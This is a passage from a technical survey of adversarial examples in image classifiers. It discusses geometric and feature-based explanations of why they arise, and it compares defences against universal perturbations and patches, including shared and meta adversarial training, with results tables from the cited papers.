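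### How much room there is off the data surface

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain adversarial examples by codimension, the dimension of the input space minus that of the data surface. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. If the data surface is taken to have 216 dimensions, its codimension is 2,856.

They assume that each class has its own surface and that an attacker may move any point on it by up to $\varepsilon$. A robust classifier must then classify every point correctly in a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around each surface. The training examples lie only on the surfaces, but the tubes extend in every dimension of the input space.

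Suppose that training guarantees the correct label within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each of $n$ examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that these balls fill at most a share

$$\frac{B_d}{B_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{n\,\varepsilon^k}{V}$$

of the tube, where $B_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions, $k$ the surface's dimension and $V$ its $k$-dimensional volume. One of their test problems has two flat square sheets, 20 units wide and 2 units apart, with a grid of 225 examples on each. Balls of radius 1 around the examples cover both sheets completely. For the tube of radius 1, the bound works out at about $3.5/d$, so the balls fill at most 29% of it in 12 dimensions and 0.7% in 502.

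The 0.7% figure makes the unconstrained space look larger than it is for shorter perturbations. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional tube lies at its outer edge, so the figure describes perturbations of almost the full length. A perturbation half as long, pointing straight off the sheet, would still end inside one of the balls about 96% of the time (arithmetic). In practice, though, training protects less of the space than the theorem assumes. When the team trained networks on attacks of radius 1, it still found adversarial examples at shorter distances, and they became easier to find as the codimension grew.

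The team also measured the angle between the perturbations and the data surface, using two concentric circles placed in spaces of increasing dimension. The table shows the share of perturbations within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, alongside the share expected for random vectors (calculated for this report).

| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
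| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the attacks are clearly biased toward leaving the surface. But almost any vector leaves it in high codimension, so the 93% figure is not evidence of a bias there. The same caution applies to photographs, where nearly all directions lead off the surface.

A classifier's vulnerability depends on how it extends its labels into empty space, not on codimension alone. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, made no errors on the two sheets at any attack size or codimension that the team tested. Its decision regions extend straight outwards from well-sampled data, so moving off the surface does not change the label. On MNIST, an attack designed for this classifier fooled it, but the altered digits began to look like digits of the other class.

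### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a reason why neural networks extend their classifications badly beyond the data. In their example, the data lie on a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with red and blue clusters arranged like the squares of a chessboard. The decision boundary of the network they trained ran almost flat along the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, where one might expect it to form vertical walls between the clusters.

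According to the model, this happens in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position, and training corrects it only where it is wrong. Where it starts above the sheet, only the red examples are on the wrong side, so they push it down. Where it starts below, the blue examples push it up. The corrections therefore mostly bring the boundary closer to the data, and this phase is called clinging. In the slower second phase, called dimpling, training bends the boundary gently around the clusters. The network can keep these dimples shallow by making its scores change steeply in the vertical direction.

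An adversarial example is then a short vertical step through the nearest dimple. The step looks like noise because it is roughly perpendicular to every direction in which real images differ, including the direction towards real images of the wrong class. It leads into a vast region of "pseudo-images" that share the wrong label, rather than into a pocket. Training put the boundary close to the data, so the network learned something about the boundary's position, but the labels far above and below the sheet are extrapolation.

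Shamir and colleagues looked for both phases in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. The average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model, but the distance was already small at the start, and an average distance is not enough to determine the boundary's shape.

They also approximated the surface of real images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and split adversarial perturbations into a part along this surface and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the label, while the part along the surface had little effect. An attack confined to the surface needed a larger perturbation, but a person could understand the result. On one handwritten 8, the part along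 the surface darkened sections of the loops, as one would to turn the 8 into a 2. On one photograph of a plane, it turned the ground blue, as if to make the plane a ship at sea.

The sizes differ partly because the autoencoder's surface typically has ten to a hundred times fewer dimensions than the input space. By the rule that Fawzi's team proved for random subspaces, an attack confined to one hundredth of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times as long, even if those dimensions are not special. The pictures are better evidence that the two kinds of direction differ.

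The model alone does not explain universal perturbations. In the example, red images change label when they move down and blue images when they move up, so one fixed vector can fool the network on only one of the two classes. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

### A surface that is known exactly

For photographs, nobody can say for certain whether a perturbed image has left the data surface. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by using computer-generated drawings. Each 60 by 60 pixel image shows a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version, called SineNet, a code of 1,200 numbers sets the sine waves that make up the curve. A program computes 100 points on the curve, works out the correct label from them and draws the image. The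 image depends only on the 200 coordinates of those points, so the data surface has at most 200 dimensions, while the pixel space has 3,600.

The team could generate as many correctly labelled images as it wanted. It trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of them, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has, without repeating any. The network classified 98.75% of new images correctly, compared with 89.35% after training on about 33,000 images.

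Kindermans and Staats then attacked the network in two ways. The ordinary attack changed the pixels by an L2 norm of 0.15, or about 0.0025 per pixel. The second attack changed the code, redrew the curve and recomputed the correct label, so every image it produced lay on the data surface. They tried nine sizes of the second attack, and the table shows the most damaging one. The last row shows the pixel attack on a network trained with random noise of standard deviation 0.08 on every pixel.

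| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New images, no attack | 98.75% |
| Pixel attack | 12.86% |
| Attack along the data surface | 94.8% |
| Pixel attack after training with noise | 92.84% |

Restricting the attack to the surface reduced errors from 87% to about 5%. The pixel attack became steadily more effective as the changes grew, but this one did not, because large changes to the code often produced curves that were easier to classify. Even with almost unlimited data, the network was much less reliable just off the surface than on it.

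Without an attack, the network mostly got hard drawings wrong, such as curves that nearly touch themselves, but the pixel attack worked on easy and hard drawings alike. The team measured how far each drawing was from one with the opposite correct label. Of the drawings that the network got wrong without an attack, 53% were within the smallest distance tested, compared with 6% of ordinary drawings. After noise training, the remaining errors were again mostly on hard drawings.

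Noise training worked so well here partly because the attack was small compared with the noise. If a flat boundary is 0.15 from a drawing, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 crosses it about 3% of the time, which is often enough for training to push the boundary back. Over 90% of the successful attacks disappeared once the noise had filled the space around each drawing with examples, and Kindermans and Staats read this as evidence that adversarial examples arise where training data are missing.

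They expect this defence to work less well for photographs, because the space around the surface grows quickly with dimension. At 120 by 120 pixels, the noise-trained network was 88.52% accurate under an attack with the same change per pixel. Other researchers had found the defence much weaker on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Sutton's team found it almost useless on CIFAR-10.

### Errors on the surface itself

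Missing off-surface data cannot explain every case. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, the adversarial examples lie exactly on the data surface. The data are two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must decide which sphere a point is on. The team trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors.

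To search for errors, the team started from a random point and took small steps that increased the network's loss, rescaling the point after each step to put it back on its sphere. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors are therefore extremely rare in the data but close to almost every example, which is how Szegedy's team described pockets. They can still be large in some directions. In one two-dimensional slice, chosen to pass through two of the worst errors, the network mislabelled the entire outer circle.

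A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates after a rotation. The network is right everywhere on both spheres if every $\alpha_i$ is between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range, but 20 million random test points again revealed no errors. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so values that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker moves the point towards the coordinates with the worst values, where they no longer cancel.

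With an unlimited supply of training points, this network learned the correct range for all 500 values. The problem was again a lack of data, although every point was still on the data surface. Even 50 million points leave a 500-dimensional sphere almost empty, so training can leave parts of the surface poorly constrained. A region can therefore be unlearned without being off the data surface. The training objective also contributed to the errors. When the simple network started from a perfect solution, training lowered the average loss but produced adversarial examples within about 1,000 steps.

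Gilmer and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this while it makes any appreciable share of errors. If it mislabels a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the average point within about 0.10 of an error. Reducing the rate to one in a million only doubles that distance, to about 0.21. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator, so even errors gathered around one pole must extend almost to the equator to make up 1% of the surface.

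The theorem is much less informative about real images. An imaginary set of errors constructed for MNIST contains 1% of the digits but is on average 6.59 away from them. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Something about the network or the features it uses must therefore make the errors so close, since the amount of test error does not.

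The spheres have a codimension of 1, which leaves hardly any room for an attack off the surface, while the SineNet drawings have a codimension of at least 3,400. Photographs are probably closer to the drawings in this respect, but they also contain much incidental detail that could help a classifier.

### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether such detail is what perturbations exploit. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label:

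$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small adversarial perturbation can make it misleading. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so nothing in it favors a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

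The main experiment has four steps.

1. Train a network normally.
2. Choose a target label for each training image, and perturb the image slightly until the network assigns that label.
3. Store the perturbed image with the target label, so that a photograph of a dog may now carry the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

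The team chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that maps each class to another. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on the ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

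Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The 43.7% is even more striking than the 63.3%, because the visible content in that training set was consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that had learned to recognise dogs by their shape would have called every test dog a cat. The new network was often right because it had learned something from the perturbations that also predicts the labels of real images. The random version is slightly less conclusive, since a perturbation can slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. Gabriel Goh showed that a classifier can gain a little accuracy this way, in a response that Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

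If the labels in adversarial regions were pure accidents, the new network should have learned nothing useful. The result also explains transfer, which the dimpled manifold model does not. Networks trained on the same kind of data tend to find the same predictive details, so a perturbation that changes those details affects them all. Among five architectures trained on images perturbed for a ResNet-50, those that learned most from the images were also the ones the ResNet's adversarial examples fooled most often.

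The explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that exploit the peculiarities of one network. They do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on images containing them does not learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues cite this work as a counterexample. Even when a network does learn to classify real images from perturbed ones, this does not prove that the features are useful for anything except assigning labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also examines the features in other settings, including self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels.

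Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric reading of the fixed-rule experiment with two classes, cats and guacamole. The first network's boundary runs slightly below the cats, so the attack moves each cat down across it and labels it guacamole. It moves the guacamole images up and labels them cats. The second network fits its boundary closely around these displaced images. An original cat is higher than any displaced cat in the training set, so it falls on the "cat" side. This could work even if real images did not vary in the vertical direction, but the second network's boundary must pass through the narrow gap between the displaced and the original images. They assume it does because, in their model, boundaries stay close to the data.

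### Illustration: a useful feature that a tiny change reverses

Two classes of points have two measurements each. The first has an average of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second has averages of +0.01 and −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Both measurements are equally informative, and either one alone gives the right answer 84% of the time. The best classifier uses both and is right 92% of the time. Its score is

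$$x_1 + 100\,x_2,$$

and it chooses the first class when the score is positive.

A typical point of the first class, $(1,\ 0.01)$, has a score of 2. Lowering the second measurement by slightly more than 0.02 makes the score negative. An attacker who could change only the first measurement would have to lower it by more than 2 to get the same result. A person who can see only the first measurement would call the small change to the second an adversarial perturbation.

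The perturbed point's second measurement, −0.01, is exactly average for the other class, and the training data cover that area well, so the point is not in unlearned space. The classifier is right to be undecided there, because the two measurements are equally strong evidence for different classes. Ignoring the second measurement would make the classifier robust but lower its accuracy from 92% to 84%. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a more general version of this problem and conclude that vulnerability arises when the distances that matter for the data differ from those that limit the attacker.

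### Do universal perturbations contain features?

Ilyas's perturbations differ for each image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues studied universal ones in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They compared the scores a network gives to the image, the perturbation and the two together. To do this, they computed the correlation between two lists of scores, which is 1 if the lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

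To check the method, they added pairs of ordinary photographs and gave the sums to VGG-19. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of these cases, the sum's scores correlated more strongly with those of the photograph whose label it shared than with the other's. The higher correlation averaged 0.74 and the lower 0.27.

Zhang and colleagues then made a universal perturbation that pushes photographs towards the label "sea lion". In the example they analyse, the network's scores for the perturbed photograph followed its scores for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the scores for the original photograph was close to 0. With moderate random noise instead, the correlation with the original was 0.91. They conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that "images behave like noise to them". A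 universal perturbation with no chosen target dominated the scores less.

For per-image perturbations, by contrast, the scores for the perturbation alone had little relation to the scores for the perturbed image. The perturbed image's scores still correlated more with those of the original image, even though the label had changed. Such a perturbation seems to form the features of the wrong class only when combined with its image.

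If images are only background noise to the perturbation, it should hardly matter which images an attacker uses to compute it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes assembled for a different task. Averaged over eight target labels, perturbations computed from COCO made VGG-19 assign the chosen label to 68.8% of ImageNet test images, compared with 71.6% for those computed from ImageNet. Plain white images and random noise worked less well as backgrounds, so it is an exaggeration to call the images noise, and the background apparently has to resemble real photographs.

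Transfer raises a more serious doubt about what kind of features these are. The "sea lion" perturbation computed for VGG-19 from COCO had the following effects.

| Tested on | Images mislabelled | Images labelled "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 92.53% | 75.61% |
| VGG-16 | 83.40% | 44.53% |
| AlexNet | 53.67% | 0.02% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.78% | 0.02% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.36% | 0.01% |

Outside the VGG family, the perturbation still caused errors, but almost never the intended one. If it contained patterns that distinguish sea lions in the photographs, other networks trained on the same photographs should have detected at least some of them, so the "sea lion" signal looks more like a peculiarity of the VGG design. The errors on other networks may have a more general cause, such as a disturbance of early layers, as Khrulkov and Oseledets suspected.

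*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) supports the same conclusion. The team found that targeted universal perturbations make more sense to people than per-image ones in two respects: their effect is concentrated in the parts that people find recognisable, and they still work when shifted to another position in the image. The team then used Ilyas's relabelling method to measure how much a new network can learn from the perturbations. Networks trained on universal perturbations classified real images less accurately than networks trained on per-image ones. A universal perturbation can therefore look more like its target class while containing less of the information that identifies the class in real images.

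In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found that moving images along particular directions in input space raises the scores of particular classes, and that networks were most vulnerable along the same directions they relied on to classify ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues agree that universal perturbations behave like features of a class, but they do not think the explanation has to involve the curvature of the decision boundary. Jetley's result is hard to reconcile with a network that has learned nothing along these directions, but it is compatible with one that learned a direction from small natural variations and extrapolates when a perturbation goes beyond them.

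### What the two explanations can share

Both explanations are consistent with a perturbation that follows a direction the network learned but ends somewhere training did not reach. In the example with two measurements, a change of 0.02 stays within the normal range of the data. A change of 0.2 in the same direction would be twenty standard deviations, far outside anything in the training set, and the classifier would be confidently wrong. Its sensitivity to the second measurement would still come from the data, but its confidence at that distance would be extrapolation.

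Shamir and colleagues describe their model as complementary to Ilyas's and associate non-robust features with the dimensions off the data surface. This association works only if "off the surface" means directions in which real images vary slightly. A useful feature has to correlate with the labels of real images, so it cannot depend only on a direction in which they do not vary at all. CIFAR-10 could contain such features, since the last 5% of its variance is spread over thousands of directions. For directions with no variation, the theorem by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi describes the vulnerability better.

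The SineNet results are also compatible with both explanations. Kindermans and Staats designed the drawings to avoid accidental correlations between the label and other details, so the results suggest that adversarial examples can arise without misleading clues in the dataset. But the drawings may still contain faint pixel patterns that accurately indicate a crossing, and Kindermans and Staats note that their results do not explicitly contradict Ilyas's account. Noise training would both make such patterns unreliable and fill the space around the surface, so its success cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

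The two accounts disagree more clearly about adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it forces a network to rely on robust features, while Shamir and colleagues argue that the network learns much the same boundary with deeper dimples.

Another of Ilyas's experiments favours the first answer. For each original training image, the team took an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original. The new images therefore preserved mainly the features that the robust network used. A fresh network, trained on them without any attacks, was accurate and also considerably more robust on normal test images. The team got the same result with different architectures. The robustness passed to other networks through the training images alone, whereas deeper dimples are a property of one network's boundary.

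## Training on universal perturbations, from 2017

If universal perturbations succeed because training did not include the inputs they create, training a network on those inputs, with their correct labels, should stop them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in the paper that introduced universal perturbations. They computed ten perturbations for VGG-F, which had the highest fooling rate of their six networks, and trained it for five more epochs on ImageNet. During this training, they added one of the ten perturbations, picked at random, to each image with probability one half.

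They then ran their algorithm again to find a new perturbation for the retrained network, with the same limit of 10 intensity levels. Its fooling rate on the validation images was 76.2%, down from 93.7%. In a second round, they computed ten more perturbations for the retrained network and trained it for another five epochs, and the fooling rate rose to 80.0%. Further rounds generally did not bring the rate below 76.2%. The retraining also slightly raised the error rate on ordinary images.

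### Ten directions out of many

A new perturbation is the right test of security, but it doesn't show how the retrained network classifies the inputs used in training. The paper doesn't report the network's fooling rate for the original ten perturbations. Training may have corrected the labels in the regions those ten lead to without changing the labels in other regions.

There were many universal perturbations besides the ten used in training, since perturbations for the same network can be nearly perpendicular to one another. If the useful directions form a 100-dimensional subspace, like the one the team tested on CaffeNet, and the ten perturbations are perpendicular, then a random vector in that subspace has, on average, 90% of its squared length in directions that training never used.

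The training images also reached only the near edge of each region, because the team scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest multiple that changed the label. Adding it at a fixed size led to more overfitting. A new perturbation can move most images well past that edge.

Repetition is another weakness of a fixed pool. With about 1.2 million training images and five epochs, this works out to roughly 300,000 appearances for each of the ten patterns. A network can learn to recognise and discount ten patterns repeated that often without becoming more robust to other perturbations. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suspect that such overfitting explains why these defences help so little.

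The VGG-F result therefore counts against the simplest version of the idea of unlearned regions, in which all universal perturbations lead into the same few gaps and training on ten of them is enough to close those gaps. It doesn't refute the broader idea that such regions exist.

### A growing collection

Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, keep every old perturbation as they add new ones. They treat training as a game between a classifier and a "conman", who picks one perturbation for the whole training set. Their method adapts fictitious play, a game-theory procedure in which each player repeatedly gives the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. It alternates thousands of ordinary training steps with a search for a perturbation that fools the current network. The collection takes little memory, because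 each perturbed copy of the dataset requires storing only one extra image, the perturbation.

Exact fictitious play would require storing every network trained and choosing one at random for each prediction. To avoid that, the team trained a single network on a weighted average of the losses that favours older data. With nine perturbations, the weights work out to 36% for the original images, 18% for the first perturbation and 0.9% for the newest. The network is therefore unlikely to lose its resistance to an old perturbation, but it adapts slowly to a new one.

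The team allowed perturbations of 16 levels on CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet, and 8 on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. It always tested with a perturbation that the network had not yet trained on. On CIFAR-10, the method lost a little accuracy on clean images, but it was the only one tested that stayed accurate under attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack almost matched accuracy on clean images. Ordinary adversarial training, which makes a separate perturbation for each image, gave no protection on CIFAR-10. Pérolat and colleagues attributed this to the size of the perturbations, since 16 levels is more than such training usually covers.

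### Updating the perturbation along with the network

The obvious cure for overfitting is to compute a new universal perturbation for every batch of training images, but Pérolat and colleagues considered that far too slow. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, found a way around the problem. A network changes very little from one batch to the next, so the last perturbation needs only a small correction. Their objective is

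$$\min_w \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l(w,\, x_i+\delta),$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $l$ for the loss on one image. In ordinary adversarial training, the maximum is inside the sum, so each image has its own worst perturbation. Here it is outside, and all the images share one.

For each batch, the method makes two updates. Leaving out a momentum term, and writing $L$ for the average loss on the batch, they are

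$$w \leftarrow w - \tau\,\nabla_w L(w,\delta), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big[\delta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(w,\delta)\big)\big].$$

The first update moves the weights a small step of size $\tau$ to reduce the loss on the perturbed batch. The second update changes the perturbation $\delta$ to increase the loss again, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ cuts any number beyond the limit back to it. The second update's step is as large as the limit, so any number in $\delta$ can go from one end of its allowed range to the other within two batches.

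The two updates need separate passes through the network, which doubles the computation needed for training. Another version takes both gradients from the same pass and adds almost no computation. The table gives the team's results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8 levels. The per-image attack takes 20 gradient steps, and the last column compares the computation used in training with that of ordinary training.

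| Training | Clean images | Universal attack | Per-image attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Per-image, one step | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% | about 2 |
| Per-image, seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% | about 8 |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% | about 2 |
| Universal, cheaper version | 93.5% | 86.1% | – | about 1 |

Universal training used a quarter of the computation of the seven-step method and was more accurate on clean images and under universal attack, but much less accurate under per-image attack. A variant that updated the perturbation with a different optimiser was almost as accurate under universal attack, at 91.6%, but only 2.6% accurate under per-image attack. Two networks can therefore resist universal perturbations almost equally well but differ greatly in how accurately they classify inputs close to individual images.

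On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 10 levels, universal training caused a larger drop in accuracy on clean images. An ordinary AlexNet classified 56.4% of clean images correctly and 3.9% under attack. Universal training changed these figures to 49.5% and 42.0%, and the version that needs less computation changed them to 48.4% and 28.3%. A larger network, ResNet-101, reached 74.4% accuracy under attack after universal training, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training.

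### Sharing a perturbation among a few images

Mummadi's team placed the maximum between the two extremes. They split each batch into groups of $s$ images and used a few gradient steps to find one perturbation for each group. With $s = 1$, this is ordinary adversarial training. As $s$ grows, the perturbation has to fool more images at once and becomes more like a universal one. If $\rho^{(s)}$ is the average loss under the worst shared perturbations, then

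$$\rho^{(1)} \ge \rho^{(2)} \ge \rho^{(4)} \ge \dots \ge \rho_{\text{uni}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{uni}}$ is the loss under the worst universal perturbation. The order follows because an attacker with two small groups can always use the same perturbation for both, so splitting a group never makes the attack weaker. Training on groups thus prepares the network for something at least as bad as a universal attack, but less extreme than a separate attack on every image. This assumes that the search gets close to the worst perturbation each time.

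Mummadi's and Shafahi's teams both had to stop a few images from dominating the search. The loss on a single image has no upper limit, so a perturbation can achieve a high total loss by making the network extremely confident in a few mistakes. Mummadi and colleagues capped each image's loss at the value it reaches when the correct label's probability falls to 20%, so lowering that probability further doesn't help the attacker.

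Shared training took 189 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, the same as ordinary adversarial training. In the team's versions of the earlier defences, training with the pool of ten perturbations took 3,118 seconds per epoch, and training with the growing collection took 3,840.

The team searched for the smallest universal perturbation that made a network misclassify 75% of test images. Its size was 14.9 levels for an ordinary ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, which had a clean accuracy of 93.3%. Training with groups of 64 raised the size to 22.7 levels without lowering clean accuracy, and to 44.1 levels when clean accuracy dropped to 89.9%.

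Ordinary, per-image adversarial training came fairly close to these results and beat both the fixed pool and the growing collection, although Pérolat's team had found it useless. The two comparisons used different training settings, and Mummadi's team did not copy the growing-collection method exactly. Still, Shafahi's results also show that per-image training protects against universal perturbations of a size it was trained for.

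The next table covers a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Every training image in these runs was perturbed, and the second column gives the maximum perturbation in levels.

| Training | Training limit | Clean accuracy | Smallest universal perturbation with 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 77.6% | 8.4 levels |
| Groups of 32 | 2 | 77.4% | 14.9 |
| Groups of 32 | 6 | 75.2% | 19.7 |
| Groups of 32 | 10 | 72.7% | 25.6 |
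| Groups of 32 | 18 | 67.0% | 30.1 |
| Per-image | 2 | 74.8% | 20.2 |
| Per-image | 4 | 71.8% | 23.9 |
| Per-image | 10 | 63.5% | 27.9 |

Mummadi and colleagues write that shared training clearly dominates per-image training here, but the advantage is small over part of the range. The two methods are nearly equal at about 75% accuracy and differ by less than two levels at about 72%. The perturbation sizes are also upper limits, because a better search might find smaller perturbations that work.

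The second row of the table matters most for the idea of filling a region. Training changed no pixel value by more than 2 levels, yet the smallest effective universal perturbation grew from 8.4 levels to 14.9. The training images stopped far short of where universal perturbations had caused most of their errors, so the network cannot have improved by seeing examples from there. Some of the regions near individual images begin within 2 levels, and correcting the labels in those apparently moved the boundary much further out as well, as one would expect from Goodfellow's linear account.

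### Perturbations that become visible

The smallest universal perturbations that fool an ordinary network look like faint, fine-grained noise, but Mummadi and colleagues found that those needed to fool hardened networks are plainly visible. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations became more structured as training used larger ones, and some looked almost like objects. In one example, the perturbation hid a cat so completely that a person could not have classified the picture either.

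The clearest case uses Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and a network that labels every pixel as road, vegetation, building and so on. The attacker picks one street scene as the target and looks for a universal perturbation that makes the network output that scene's labels for any picture. The attack succeeds if 95% of the pixels get the target's labels. The table shows the smallest successful perturbation the team found, and its last column covers perturbations made for a single picture.

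| Training | Universal, with a target scene | Universal, any errors | Per-image, with a target scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 levels | 8.5 levels | about a quarter of 11 |
| Per-image | 62.5 | 25 | 11 |
| Groups of 5 | 111.7 | 47.8 | 5.9 |

On clean images, both hardened networks scored about 45%, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary network, on a measure of how well the labelled areas overlap with the correct ones. At 111.7 levels out of 255, the perturbation contains recognisable patterns of the target scene and overwhelms the original picture.

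Shafahi's team reported the apparent opposite, that universal perturbations have *less* structure for hardened networks than for ordinary ones. The results probably differ because of the perturbations' size. Shafahi's team kept theirs within 8 or 10 levels, and most failed at that size, whereas Mummadi's team enlarged the perturbation until it worked.

When a perturbation adds recognizable tree shapes to an image and the hardened network labels the image as trees, the network is responding to something it learned correctly. Its wrong labels under these large perturbations are therefore not arbitrary extrapolation. This does not explain why faint, noise-like perturbations fooled the ordinary network. Training may have constrained directions that the data had left free, which would fit the dimpled manifold model, or it may have made the network stop using faint but useful textures, which would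 fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

Accuracy on clean images helps somewhat in choosing between the two explanations. Constraining empty directions removes no information from the network, so it should hardly reduce clean accuracy, while giving up useful textures should reduce it more. In the 200-class results for shared training, clean accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points with the increase from 8.4 to 14.9 levels, and by almost 5 with the increase from 14.9 to 25.6. Part of the vulnerability may therefore have come from directions that carry no useful information, and part from details that do predict the label. This evidence is only suggestive, because a network of limited size may also lose accuracy when it has more to learn, and a perturbation of 25 levels hides some real detail.

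In the Cityscapes table, shared training gave more protection than per-image training against universal perturbations but less against perturbations made for one picture, as the last column shows. Mummadi and colleagues explain that a perturbation made for one picture can both add structure from the target scene and erase existing edges, while a universal perturbation can only add structure, because it has to work on pictures it was not designed around. Shared training therefore mostly teaches the network to resist added structure.

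Hardening also weakens the dominant labels. On the 200-class dataset, the ordinary network gave almost all perturbed images the same wrong label, while the hardened networks spread their errors over many labels. The team suggests repeating Jetley, Lord and Torr's analysis of vulnerable directions on a defended network.

### Stronger attacks and meta adversarial training

A defence can look better than it is if the search for new perturbations is weak. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, tested several defences with four kinds of search. One started from random noise and another from real images. A third was limited to smooth, low-frequency patterns, and the last started from perturbations that had worked earlier in training. They ran most of these with many settings and kept the most damaging result.

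They also proposed a defence that stores 1,000 patterns, each with a randomly assigned target label and step size. For every training image, it draws a few patterns, picks the most damaging one and improves it with five gradient steps. The network trains on the perturbed image, and the stored pattern moves a quarter of the way towards the improved one. The different targets keep the patterns from all exploiting the same weakness. Universal adversarial training is roughly the special case with one pattern and one gradient step, where the improved pattern completely replaces the stored one.

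The paper is mainly about adversarial patches, which replace a small area of the image (14% here) instead of changing the whole image slightly. The table also includes the team's test of ordinary universal perturbations with a limit of 20 levels. All figures are accuracies on Tiny ImageNet, and "strongest" means the lowest accuracy across the four searches.

| Training | Perturbation: clean | Random start | Strongest | Patch: clean | Random start | Strongest |
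|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 3% | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| Per-image | 48% | 33% | 21% | 57% | 6% | 6% |
| Shared | – | – | – | 58% | 7% | 6% |
| Universal | 46% | 23% | 17% | 49% | 41% | 9% |
| Meta | 48% | 42% | 39% | 59% | 56% | 53% |

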